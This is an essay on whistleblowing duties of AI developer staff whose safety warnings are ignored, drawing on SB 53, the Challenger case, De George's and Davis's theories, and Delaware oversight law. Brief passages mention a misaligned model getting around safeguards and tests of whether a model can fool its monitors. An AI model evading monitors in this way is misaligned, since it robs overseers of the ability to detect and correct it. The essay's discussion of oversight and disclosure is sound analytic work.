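# Disclosure duties of insiders whose safety concerns are not acted on

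## What duties are in question when a safety concern is not acted on?

An employee who finds something dangerous at work will normally tell a manager and expect the manager to deal with it. Sometimes the manager doesn't, and the question is then what the employee owes the employer and the people in danger. This is an old question in ethics and employment law, and auditors, lawyers, engineers and nuclear staff all have rules about it. More recently, employees of AI companies have been asking it too, because they may know things about a model that nobody outside the company knows.

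In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a company that trains large AI models tests them for dangerous abilities. She finds that an unreleased model can give someone with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon, which crosses a danger threshold in the company's own published rules. She sends a written report to the head of her department. Three weeks later she has had no answer, and the company's engineers are using the model every day to write code.

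She is an insider, which here means an employee, officer, contractor or outside evaluator who knows something through work for an organisation. Her company is a frontier developer, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, sets the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (text reproduced in AGORA, 2025, *California SB 53 September 2025*).

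### Duty, permission and protection

When people ask whether the evaluator "should be able to" tell someone, they are usually asking about several rules at once. A duty to report requires her to report, and she does wrong or risks a penalty if she stays silent. A permission to report releases her from confidentiality and leaves the choice to her. A protection forbids retaliation for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion or legal threats, or compensates her for it.

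An insider can have a duty to disclose, permission to disclose, or protection from retaliation without having the other two. Suppose she belongs to a professional body whose code obliges members to warn the authorities of a danger to life. She then has a duty to disclose, but her contract still forbids it and no statute stops the company from dismissing her if she does. Suppose instead that no such code applies, but the company has signed a waiver letting staff take risk information to a regulator. She may then go to the regulator but doesn't have to, and the company can still dismiss her for going. Or suppose a statute bars the company from dismissing or demoting staff who go to a regulator, but leaves confidentiality agreements as they were. The company can then still ask a court to enforce her agreement.

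Statutes tend to combine these rules, which is partly why people confuse them. SB 53 includes both a permission to report and a protection against retaliation, mainly for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a policy or contract to stop these employees from taking certain information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior, and may not retaliate against those who do. The employees need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act does not oblige them to report.

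The Act's reporting duties fall on the company, which has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the company need not report a danger that has not yet become an incident. A large developer must, however, send the same office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The evaluator's result might therefore reach the state eventually, in condensed form. Until then, she may be one of the few people with any right to pass it on, and that right depends on her employment status. LawAI concludes that SB 53 would give her no protection if she did the same tests for an outside evaluation firm.

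### Reporting up and reporting out

Reporting up means telling someone higher in the same organisation, as far as the board of directors. Reporting out means telling someone outside it, such as a regulator, the police, a legislator, a journalist or the public. The evaluator has so far reported up one level, and there are more levels above that. Ethicists and legislators differ on whether she has to go through those levels before reporting out, and this is one of their main points of disagreement.

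Reporting out covers very different recipients. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) divides them into the employer, the government, and everybody else, with the press as the typical member of the last group. A government office can keep a report confidential. In California, for instance, a covered employee's report under SB 53 is exempt from the state's public records law. A newspaper publishes what it learns, so the company's competitors can read it too. SB 53 reflects this difference by not explicitly protecting disclosure to the public, even, as LawAI notes, where danger is imminent.

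### Four ways a concern goes unheeded

Strictly, a concern is unheeded when someone with authority to act received it and then rejected it, ignored it or left it without a decision. The evaluator doesn't yet know whether her concern meets this definition.

Her report may never have reached a decision-maker. The head of department may have been on leave, or may have mistaken it for a routine result and filed it. If so, nobody has refused to act on her concern, and her next step is to find the person who can decide.

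Or the right person read it, disagreed, and had reasons that he was willing to state.

A concern may also be left undecided, in which case the company takes the risk without anyone having chosen to accept it. For example, a committee might ask for the test to be run again, and then for it to be run on the next version, while the engineers go on using the model.

Finally, someone may have suppressed the concern by cutting the result from the summary for the board, telling the insider not to put such things in writing, or reminding her in a friendly way of the agreement she signed.

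These cases look much alike to the employee, because she may hear nothing in any of them, even when someone considered her concern and had reasons for rejecting it. SB 53 partly fixes this. A large developer must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously, and must send whoever used it a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. An employee who uses the channel should at least find out whether anyone is looking into the matter, though that doesn't ensure a good decision.

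A reasoned rejection is the hardest of the four cases. If the report was lost, stalled or buried, something went wrong with the handling, and the insider can complain about that without having to be right about the model. After a reasoned rejection, the procedure has worked, because someone with authority heard her concern and disagreed, and that person may be right.

Some made-up numbers show how easily that could happen. Suppose that of every 100 models the company tests, 20 are past the threshold and 80 are not. Her test flags 18 of the 20 dangerous models (90%), but also 16 of the 80 harmless ones (20%). Of the 34 alarms, 18 are real, or about 53%. A manager who suspects a false alarm would be right nearly half the time, and he may have seen a second test that she hasn't. But a 53% chance of a real danger is ample reason for a safeguard, so the error rate alone can't justify doing nothing.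 The manager needs a further argument, such as a better test with a different result or an existing safeguard she didn't know about.

A lot depends on the reason given for not acting. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article carried by DT Next, describes messages viewed by the Times in which executives answered two employees worried about the monitoring of tests by pointing to the release schedule. A company spokesperson said that it takes such concerns seriously. A deadline is a reason, but it doesn't address the claim that the tests are unsafe. If an employee is instead told that her test overstates the risk, and why, she has to consider seriously that she is mistaken.

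Well-informed people also disagree about AI risk in good faith. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts of the two companies' internal debates from more than two dozen people. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models, while others thought companies should stop training new ones entirely. Inside knowledge evidently doesn't settle the question, so an employee can't treat being overruled as proof that management is reckless. But employees also told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety, and a manager responsible for a launch is hardly neutral about whether to delay it.

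### Safety facts and capability facts

The evaluator knows that the model can help someone make a weapon. This is a capability fact, meaning information about what an AI model, even an unreleased one, can do. The evaluator also knows that staff are using the model without a safeguard the company promised. This is a safety fact, meaning information about a hazard, an incident or a failed safeguard.

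A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that studies AI risk, found that twelve companies had such frameworks in December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development. The companies revise these frameworks, so an insider has to check which version applies.

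Whether a company has broken a promise can depend on the wording of its safety framework. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs security controls during development, but the company has until deployment to put in place the main safeguards against severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development too, whatever the plans for release. Under rules like these, the evaluator's company could be fully compliant after three weeks of apparent inaction, or clearly in breach, depending on which threshold the model reached.

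Outsiders can seldom know any of this. Once a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and rivals study it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only by staff produces no such signals. Regulators have no reliable way of their own to learn which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. US nuclear regulators, by contrast, keep inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. The internal version of an AI model can also be riskier than the one sold to customers. Kwon and Casper describe staff using "helpful-only" models, built to comply with any request, and giving internal systems access to code and infrastructure that no customer's chatbot gets.

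The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reported that companies already used systems internally, sometimes long before release, and warned that they might have reasons never to release the strongest ones. By November 2026, according to Mills's anonymous sources, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models internal permanently. The sources also described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. But some of the evidence is public, since both companies have presented mathematical work from models that customers can't use.

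Developers volunteer some facts. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) record in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model before release and stated that staff had used it widely during the later stages of development. They recommend that developers disclose much more, including how long internal models run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get the model to fool its monitors. An employee on the right team could answer most of these questions from memory. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues also find that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for AI developers specifies what information about internal use a company should disclose.

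Many of the risks also involve no breach of the law, so an investigation can't depend on one. In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A year later, Wilson and colleagues still found no US law specifically on the development of dangerous AI. In California, SB 53 has since made it illegal for a large developer to fail to comply with its own safety framework, but the Act leaves much uncovered. For example, LawAI observes that a cyberattack that a human directs a model to carry out doesn't count as a catastrophic risk under the Act, however large the attack.

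### Confidentiality

The evaluator also has a competing duty of confidentiality, because she promised when she took the job to keep what she learns through work to herself. This duty rests on her contract, often on a separate non-disclosure agreement, and on trade secret law, which covers business information that gives a company an edge because others don't have it.

A duty of confidentiality can prevent harm as well as silence employees. Charnock and colleagues, who want far more disclosure than developers now make, concede that details of computing use could alert rivals to a new training run long before release, and that public news of a shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own work. Details of safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, to get around them. A careless disclosure might therefore increase the danger the employee wanted to reduce.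 *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepts that people who report concerns should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that concerns should go first through an adequate anonymous process to the board, regulators and an independent body. Until such a process exists, it argues, employees should stay free to go to the public.

Confidentiality agreements also keep people from making disclosures that the law might allow. In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached their signed agreements. Yet the US Defend Trade Secrets Act exempts whistleblowers who disclose trade secrets to an attorney or a government official, but not those who disclose them to the press.

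Wilson and colleagues argue that the conflict is often smaller than it looks, because a company's testing method may be a trade secret while a finding of substantial risk may not be. This distinction works well for safety facts, since the evaluator could tell a regulator that a model crossed the company's threshold on a given date and that nobody added the safeguard, without revealing how the company trained it. It is harder to apply to facts about capabilities, because if she told a newspaper the same thing, rivals would learn what the company has managed to build.

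## Is an employee morally obliged to go outside when managers do not act?

The evaluator promised to keep the company's information confidential, but this doesn't settle what she owes to the people a biological weapon could kill. Most philosophers who write about whistleblowing think an employee may sometimes break such a promise, but they disagree about when she has a duty to. Some base that duty on the harm she could prevent, some on her own part in a wrong, and some on her job. These views lead to different answers in the evaluator's case.

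### De George's conditions

The usual starting point is a set of conditions by Richard De George, a business ethicist. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* describes it as the standard framework in the field. De George offered it as a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations, and Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his wording. An employee may go public about the safety of a product if:

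1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. she has made her concerns known to her superiors; and
3. having got no satisfaction from them, she has exhausted the channels inside the corporation, including the board of directors.

For an obligation to go public, De George adds two conditions:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
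5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

The reasons behind the list are fairly intuitive. Disclosure hurts the company and the people who work there, so a minor fault doesn't justify it. Going through internal channels gives managers a chance to fix the problem and the employee a chance to find out if she is mistaken. Documents matter because outsiders can't check a bare accusation. And it seems harsh to demand that someone wreck her career for a disclosure that will change nothing.

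De George wrote that disclosure is permissible if the employee meets the first three conditions, which leaves open that it might be permissible in other cases too. But he wrote that the last two have to hold before she is obliged to disclose, so on his view an employee who lacks either documents or good evidence that disclosure would work has no obligation.

The evaluator meets the condition about harm if her test is right. The Ethics Centre's version covers harm from a firm's "product or policy", so it can apply even though the company isn't selling the model. She has also told a superior, but she has gone up only one level, so De George's rule doesn't yet permit her to call a newspaper. That rule is about going public, and a confidential report to a regulator presumably needs less justification.

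One objection to De George's rule that employees should exhaust internal channels first is that those channels may be too slow, or may lead back to the person who suppressed the report. De George can reply that he offered a rule of thumb, and that employees don't need to exhaust a channel that can't work. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the rule easier to get around, since an employee who is already convinced of the danger will tend to judge every channel too slow.

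The requirement of strong evidence that disclosure will work is harder to defend. Hardly anyone knows in advance how the public or a regulator will react, so this requirement would oblige almost no one to speak. Later versions of the theory require only a reasonable chance of success, which is easier to defend.

### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

The case philosophers argue about most is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints between the sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the seals and let hot gas escape. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice-president for engineering in a memo that a failed seal could kill the crew.

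On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next morning, he and his colleagues argued against the launch in a conference call with NASA. Thiokol first recommended waiting, but NASA managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's side left the call to confer, and four of its managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

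Boisjoly didn't go to anyone else that night. Afterwards, he gave evidence and internal documents to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. Thiokol sidelined him and he later left the company.

On De George's conditions, Boisjoly was perhaps permitted to go outside on the night before the launch, but he had no obligation to. The threatened harm was extremely serious, and he had told his superiors. He hadn't gone to the board, but he had only a few hours. His evidence was the weaker point. The engineers had signs that cold made leaks worse, but not enough data to prove it, and experienced people at NASA were unconvinced. It is also hard to name anyone he could have telephoned that evening who would have stopped the countdown. Engineers' professional codes, which make public safety a duty of the profession, are a separate matter.

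Boisjoly's testimony is a harder case for the theory. It could not prevent the harm he had warned about, because the crew had already died. Yet most people would say he was right to testify, and many would say he had to.

### Complicity in a wrong

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, uses Boisjoly's testimony to test a rival theory. He argues that the standard theory, the kind De George holds, conflicts with what we know about actual whistleblowers in too many cases to treat them as exceptions. Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, lists three paradoxes that Davis describes. The paradox of burden is that whistleblowers suffer heavily, although a duty to help strangers normally requires much less than ruining oneself. The paradox of missing harm is that some famous whistleblowers revealed wrongs where there was no harm left to prevent. The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers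 often fail to prevent any harm, although the theory bases their duty on prevention.

On Davis's alternative, an employee must disclose to avoid being complicit in a wrong. Roughly, this duty applies when she belongs to the organisation voluntarily and what she knows comes from her work for it. She must also believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and that her own work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. Both beliefs must be justified and true. Davis does not require that disclosure will work.

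This better explains why an employee may be obliged to sacrifice so much. We expect people to give up their jobs rather than help poison a stranger, but we don't usually expect them to do so to rescue one. It also explains why Boisjoly had reason to testify even though the crew were already dead. If Thiokol's managers gave the commission a misleading account of the decision and he said nothing, his engineering work would have become part of that account.

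Kline replies that the paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of the standard theory, or on misreadings of cases such as Challenger and the Ford Pinto, a car with a notorious fuel-tank defect. An obvious defense of the standard theory on Challenger is that shuttles were going to fly again, so an honest account of the seals could protect later crews. This answers the paradox of missing harm fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the paradox of burden, because Boisjoly would still have sacrificed a great deal for a modest chance of helping.

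Kline's main objection is that Davis can't explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even when disclosure damages a company's reputation, eliminates jobs and lowers shareholder value. If whistleblowing were mainly a way to avoid complicity, it isn't clear why the public should accept these losses. A defender of Davis can answer that legislators and whistleblowers may have different reasons. A legislature can protect witnesses to prevent harm, while a witness testifies because he refuses to take part in a lie. I think this answer saves the theory as an account of the employee's duty, but anyone who gives it concedes that we can't use complicity to decide what the law should protect.

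On Davis's view, whether the evaluator has a duty to go outside depends on what her work does for the company. If the company tells the public that it tests its models for dangerous abilities but ignores the results, she has that duty because her tests help to make a false assurance believable. A cook in the staff canteen who overhears the same result has no such duty, since his work contributes nothing to the assurance. This seems odd if thousands of lives are at stake. Davis's defenders can say that the cook still has the duty everyone has to warn people of danger, and that complicity gives the evaluator a further one.

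Some philosophers extend complicity to people like the cook. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* discusses bystanders who see a colleague being harassed and say nothing. They can count as complicit even if they neither helped cause the harassment nor meant to support it. If that is right, someone can share in a wrong by failing to object, and the evaluator can't avoid complicity by pointing out that other people run the model.

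### Whistleblowing as part of the job

Another view treats reporting as ordinary work rather than as a rescue or an escape from guilt. Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, distinguish "extrema ratio" views, which treat disclosure as a last resort, from "deontic" views, which treat it as a duty. Bocchiola and Ceva develop the deontic view as part of an ethics of office in *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within*. On their view, people who hold positions in an institution share responsibility for examining and correcting what it does, so reporting wrongdoing is part of their job, much as a bookkeeper's job includes pointing out that the accounts don't balance.

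On this view, if nobody reads the evaluator's report, she should press for an answer and take her concern to the next level, without first working out whether this will succeed.

*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* raises two objections to a closely related theory by Ceva and Ferretti. The first is that disclosure should stay a last resort and not become common practice. The second is that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to stop a wrong, so they can't all be equally responsible for it. Both objections apply here too, but neither is fatal. Ceva and Bocchiola think the two families of views work best together, so routine reporting inside an organisation can be a duty while going to the press remains exceptional. The duty can also increase with rank, so the head of department, who could stop engineers from using the model, would have a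 stronger duty than the evaluator, who can only tell people about it.

This reasoning is harder to apply to a private company. A public official's position comes with a public mandate, whereas the company created the evaluator's post and can redefine it at any time. Its published safety framework is something like a mandate, since it sets out publicly what her tests are for, but the company can rewrite that too.

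### How much risk she has to take

Anyone who can pull a drowning child out of a pond and only get their clothes wet ought to do it. If the child is in a fast river, most people would accept a weak swimmer staying on the bank and calling for help. Whistleblowers are often in a position closer to the weak swimmer's. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) mentions demotion, bullying, dismissal and imprisonment as reasons to hesitate before calling whistleblowing obligatory. On this view, speaking out is admirable but goes beyond what morality requires.

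In *Risky rescues and the duty to blow the whistle*, Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu (2010) examine how far a whistleblower can be compared to a Good Samaritan. They accept that a moral duty to blow the whistle may be defensible, but argue against making it a legal duty. The law would have to specify who should know what, keep the risk to the whistleblower low and deal adequately with mistaken concerns, and they argue that these conditions are not met. Whether AI developers' staff should have such a legal duty is a separate debate.

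The same three problems affect the moral duty. It is hard to blame the evaluator for not telling the right office if nobody can say which office that is. And the less protection she has, the more demanding a duty to speak becomes.

Accepting threats as an excuse does not let an employer cancel its employees' duties by frightening them, because a threat excuses only the person under threat. The danger remains, and the employer becomes more responsible for the silence. The excuse also weakens as the danger grows. The prospect of losing a job is a good excuse for not reporting a minor defect, but a much weaker one for not reporting a serious chance of mass death.

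### Whether loyalty counts

Part of the disagreement is about whether whistleblowing needs a justification. The philosopher Sissela Bok argued that whistleblowers breach loyalty by accusing their own side, so they need reasons strong enough to outweigh that breach. Ronald Duska replied that nobody can owe loyalty to a company. He argued that loyalty belongs to relationships in which people make sacrifices for each other without expecting payment, and a company employs people to make money.

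Textbooks still treat this question as unsettled. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* notes that some scholars regard whistleblowing as disloyal by definition, while others question this. Rozeboom, in *Whistle-blowing and Conflicts of Interest*, adopts a definition of a whistleblower as someone who would normally owe the organisation loyalty and confidentiality.

One objection to Duska is that employees do make sacrifices for colleagues and for a shared purpose, and those colleagues may lose their jobs after a scandal. He can accept that harm to colleagues counts without accepting that the company itself has a claim. An objection to Bok is that an employee may report out of loyalty to what the company was supposed to be doing. This does not refute Bok's position, because she held only that loyalty has weight, not that it always outweighs other considerations.

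Even if Duska is right that employees owe their companies no loyalty, the evaluator promised confidentiality, and that promise still counts. The dispute over loyalty mostly affects how strong her reasons for going outside must be.

### When informed colleagues disagree

Suppose the head of department does answer the evaluator and gives reasons for rejecting her concern. Nineteen colleagues have seen the same results. Some agree with her, more agree with him, and all of them are honest. She estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe.

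De George's conditions fit this case badly because they concern harm that *will* happen. A natural fix is to multiply probabilities. If disclosure would prevent the catastrophe one time in five, it cuts the risk from 10% to 8%. For a disaster that would kill 10,000 people, that saves 200 lives on average. But a one-in-five chance of success is far from strong evidence that disclosure will work, so the strict version of De George's rule would not require her to disclose. This is a good reason to prefer the softer version for catastrophic risks.

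But the calculation starts from her own figure of 10%, which colleagues who know as much as she does think is far too high. If her evidence doesn't convince them, it may not convince an impartial observer either, although colleagues who own shares in the company aren't fully impartial.

Davis's theory can apply even if no catastrophe happens, because exposing the public to an unjustified risk can be wrong when no one is harmed. But it applies only if the wrong is real, and the colleagues dispute whether the risk is justified. The evaluator has a stronger case if the company has broken a published promise.

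### The unilateralist's curse

Insiders have a further reason for caution when many people hold the same information. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value with some random error, and the action happens as soon as one person thinks it is worthwhile. That person has the most favourable estimate, which is likely to be too high, just as the winner of an auction is likely to have overestimated the prize's value.

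If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly going public, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, if 20 colleagues each have a 5% chance of wrongly going public, the probability that all of them stay silent is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the probability that at least one wrongly goes public is about 64%.

The figure depends heavily on the assumption that colleagues make mistakes independently. Colleagues read the same reports and talk to each other, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If they always made the same mistakes together, the figure would fall back to 5%. For a real team, it would be somewhere in between.

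Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can share evidence and reasoning first, or set a higher bar for acting. In a simple version of the model, where the true value of the action and each person's error both typically vary by about one unit, a lone decision-maker would act on any estimate above zero. With two people, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54 units, and with four, only above 1 unit. So the evaluator should require disclosure to look clearly better than silence, by a margin that grows with the number of people who could disclose.

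The remaining way is to defer to the group while still disagreeing with it, or in their slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". People can do this by following existing laws and institutions, holding a vote, or acting only if they think a majority would approve. Under the first method, reporting to an office the law designates for that purpose looks quite different from leaking to a newspaper, because the evaluator hands the decision to an institution instead of making it for everyone.

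The main objection also comes from whistleblowing. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, and most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful acts of defiance may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They add that the imagined vote could include outsiders affected by the decision, many of whom would have supported Ellsberg. The choice of voters could decide the matter for the evaluator, since 20 employees and the people at risk from a weapon could easily vote differently.

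The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues from the historical record that acting alone has usually been beneficial. It says Bostrom and colleagues concede this, but they concede less. They write that it is unclear whether universal conformity would have done good, and that other pressures may already have held people back too much. In that case, the curse would have partly corrected that bias, and more conformity would make things worse.

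### When everyone waits for someone else

Employees have strong reasons to keep quiet. *The Sound of Silence*, by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, describes fear of reprisal as a powerful force that stops people from acting on their conscience. Silence is also easier when many people know about a problem. Rozeboom describes the familiar thought that someone should speak up, followed by the question "Why me?"

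Even when everyone agrees that a report is needed, having more witnesses can make it less likely that anyone reports. Suppose several colleagues know of a danger, and each considers the personal harm from reporting half as bad as nobody reporting. Each would report if he knew nobody else would, but would rather someone else did it. If each reports just often enough that the others are indifferent between reporting and waiting, two colleagues both stay silent 25% of the time. With 20 colleagues, each has only about a 3.6% chance of reporting, and all of them stay silent about 48% of the time.

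Fear counteracts the unilateralist's curse by preventing mistaken disclosures, but it also prevents justified ones. Suppose each of 20 colleagues independently has a 5% chance of going public when that would be a mistake, and a 30% chance when it would be right. Without fear, someone discloses in 64% of the mistaken cases and almost all of the right ones. If fear silences nine out of ten of those who would have spoken, these figures fall to about 10% and 46%.

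The evaluator therefore can't settle the matter by counting colleagues. If many of them would readily leak and face little risk, she should doubt her own confidence. If they are frightened, or each assumes that someone else has already reported, their silence is very weak evidence about whether the danger is real. It helps to ask them what they think and whether anyone has reported. If they agree that a report is needed, they can also agree on who will make it.

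### Resigning in silence

On De George's view, leaving without explanation doesn't change an employee's duty to disclose, even though she stops taking part and keeps her promise of confidentiality. If she has the evidence and a good chance of preventing the harm, she is still obliged to disclose after she leaves, since her departure doesn't make the model any safer. If she lacks either, she may keep quiet whether she leaves or stays.

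Under Davis's theory, resigning does more to release an employee from the duty to go outside, because her future work no longer contributes to the wrong. But her past work may still contribute, for example if the company keeps citing her tests as proof that it takes safety seriously. She would then have to correct that impression, not just leave quietly. Resignation helps even less if silence itself can amount to complicity.

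On the view that reporting is part of the job, resigning ends an employee's job but doesn't make up for any reporting she failed to do while she held it. She should at least tell someone with authority about her concern and why she is leaving, so that the organisation still has a chance to correct itself. Bok's concern for loyalty supports leaving quietly instead, unless the danger is serious enough to outweigh it.

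By the comparison with rescue, an employee who stayed silent for fear of dismissal loses that excuse once she has decided to leave anyway. She may still face a lawsuit or trouble finding work, but the risk is smaller than it was, so the duty is harder to avoid.

Quiet resignations also change the group that stays. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote can be skewed if it leaves out people who gave up the ability to act because they thought the action was a bad idea. Similarly, if the employees most worried about a developer's model leave one by one without saying why, those who remain will agree more and more that it is safe, and a new evaluator may take their agreement as evidence of its safety.

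## What do employment and company law require of employees and officers?

Employment and company law mostly cover the evaluator's duties to her company, not to the people a weapon could kill. They require her to report some things to her superiors, and they require more of the executives and directors above her. With narrow exceptions, they don't require anyone to report anything outside the company.

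### What an employee must tell her employer

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on behalf of another party, the principal, and under the principal's control. The evaluator is an agent, and the company is her principal.

Section 8.11 of the Restatement requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows, has reason to know or should know, if the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's duties. The agent doesn't have to share facts if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else. For instance, a contractor who tests models for two developers may have to keep one developer's results from the other. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023), a Delaware Court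 of Chancery ruling, quotes the section in full.

The evaluator's result is material to her job, so she had to report it, and she did. An agent meets this duty by making a reasonable effort and following the principal's directions, so one clear report to the right person can be enough. But her principal is the company, not the head of department. If she has reason to think he never saw the report or is hiding it from the directors, a reasonable effort probably includes telling someone else in the company.

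English law depends more on seniority. The House of Lords held in Bell v Lever Brothers (1932) that employees need not volunteer their own misconduct, but the courts have treated colleagues' misconduct differently. In a 1936 case, a company chairman promised a general manager that he would keep his job if he supplied proof of the managing director's dishonesty. The manager did so, but the company dismissed him anyway. The Court of Appeal held that he couldn't enforce the promise because he already had a duty to give the information. According to Brightmine's *Swain v West (Butchers) Ltd*, the rule is that an employer may ask about colleagues' misconduct and the employee must answer.

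In *Sybron Corporation v Rochem* (1983), a manager had taken part in a fraud with his subordinates and then retired on a company pension. The Court of Appeal held that he should have reported their fraud, even though nobody had asked him about it and reporting it would have exposed his own part. But the court did not recognise a general duty to report fellow employees. The duty depends on the employee's position (LCCSA, *Sybron Corporation & Anor v Rochem Ltd (1983)*, 1983).

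At an English AI developer, a head of department who learned that his staff had secretly switched off the monitoring of a model would probably have to report them. A junior engineer who learned that her colleagues had done so might not, unless a manager asked her or her contract required it. After a 2015 ruling that a teacher's contract did not oblige him to disclose an allegation against himself, K&L Gates' *The Basildon Academies v Amadi* (2015) advised employers to state disclosure duties clearly in their contracts. An AI developer could include a duty to disclose safety hazards.

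All these duties are owed to the employer, which can also relax them. Section 8.11 is subject to the principal's instructions, so a company can tell staff which results it wants and where to send them. The section's exception for superior duties limits what an agent must tell the company, but doesn't create a duty to warn anyone else. If the evaluator's company receives her report and ignores it, she has still done what the section requires.

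### Silence about a crime

In the United States and England, people who know of a serious crime generally have no duty to tell the police, partly because the common law has been reluctant to punish people for failing to act. A general duty to inform would also force people to decide, on partial evidence and at the risk of prosecution, whether a neighbour or colleague had committed a crime.

US federal law has an offence called misprision of felony, which carries up to three years in prison. Its wording covers a person who knows that someone has committed a federal felony, "conceals" it and doesn't report it to the authorities as soon as possible. Federal courts require both the concealment and the failure to report, so a person who stays silent commits the offence only if they also take an active step to hide the crime, such as destroying evidence or lying to an investigator. England abolished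 its own offence of misprision in 1967.

An executive at the evaluator's company who knowingly gives a federal agency false test results may be committing a felony. The evaluator doesn't commit misprision if she finds out and says nothing, but she may if she deletes the original results to keep investigators from finding them. In the case as it stands, though, there may be no crime to conceal, because a dangerous model isn't in itself a felony and breaches of SB 53 lead to civil penalties.

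There are exceptions. Ohio makes it an offence to knowingly fail to report a felony. In the United Kingdom, it is a crime to withhold, without a reasonable excuse, information that a person knows or believes might help prevent an act of terrorism. The UK law could apply to an employee who sees a customer using a model to plan an attack, but is unlikely to apply to one who knows only that the model could help with an attack.

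### What directors have to find out

Directors and officers are fiduciaries, meaning they must act loyally for the company's benefit. The law of the state where a company is incorporated usually governs its directors' duties, even if its offices are elsewhere. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so a San Francisco developer's board may answer to Delaware's courts.

The central case is *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million to settle claims arising from illegal payments to doctors, and shareholders sued its directors for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement, but wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for bringing them important information. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can be liable if they "utterly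 failed" to set up any reporting system, which Laster calls an information-systems claim, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, which he calls a red-flags claim. A red flag is a sign of wrongdoing or serious trouble.

For years, such claims almost always failed, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed. The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety and no schedule for discussing it. Managers had received worrying test results, but the minutes showed no sign that they had told the directors, who heard mostly favourable news. Mayer Brown notes that the court called food safety "mission critical" for the company. Blue Bell's managers dealt with health inspectors, but the directors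 still needed a way to hear about safety themselves.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board didn't discuss safety regularly, and that employees' safety complaints to management had no regular route to the directors. They also alleged that the board treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court allowed the claims to go ahead, and the directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The passengers' families received none of this money because the case was a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf and in which any damages go to the company.

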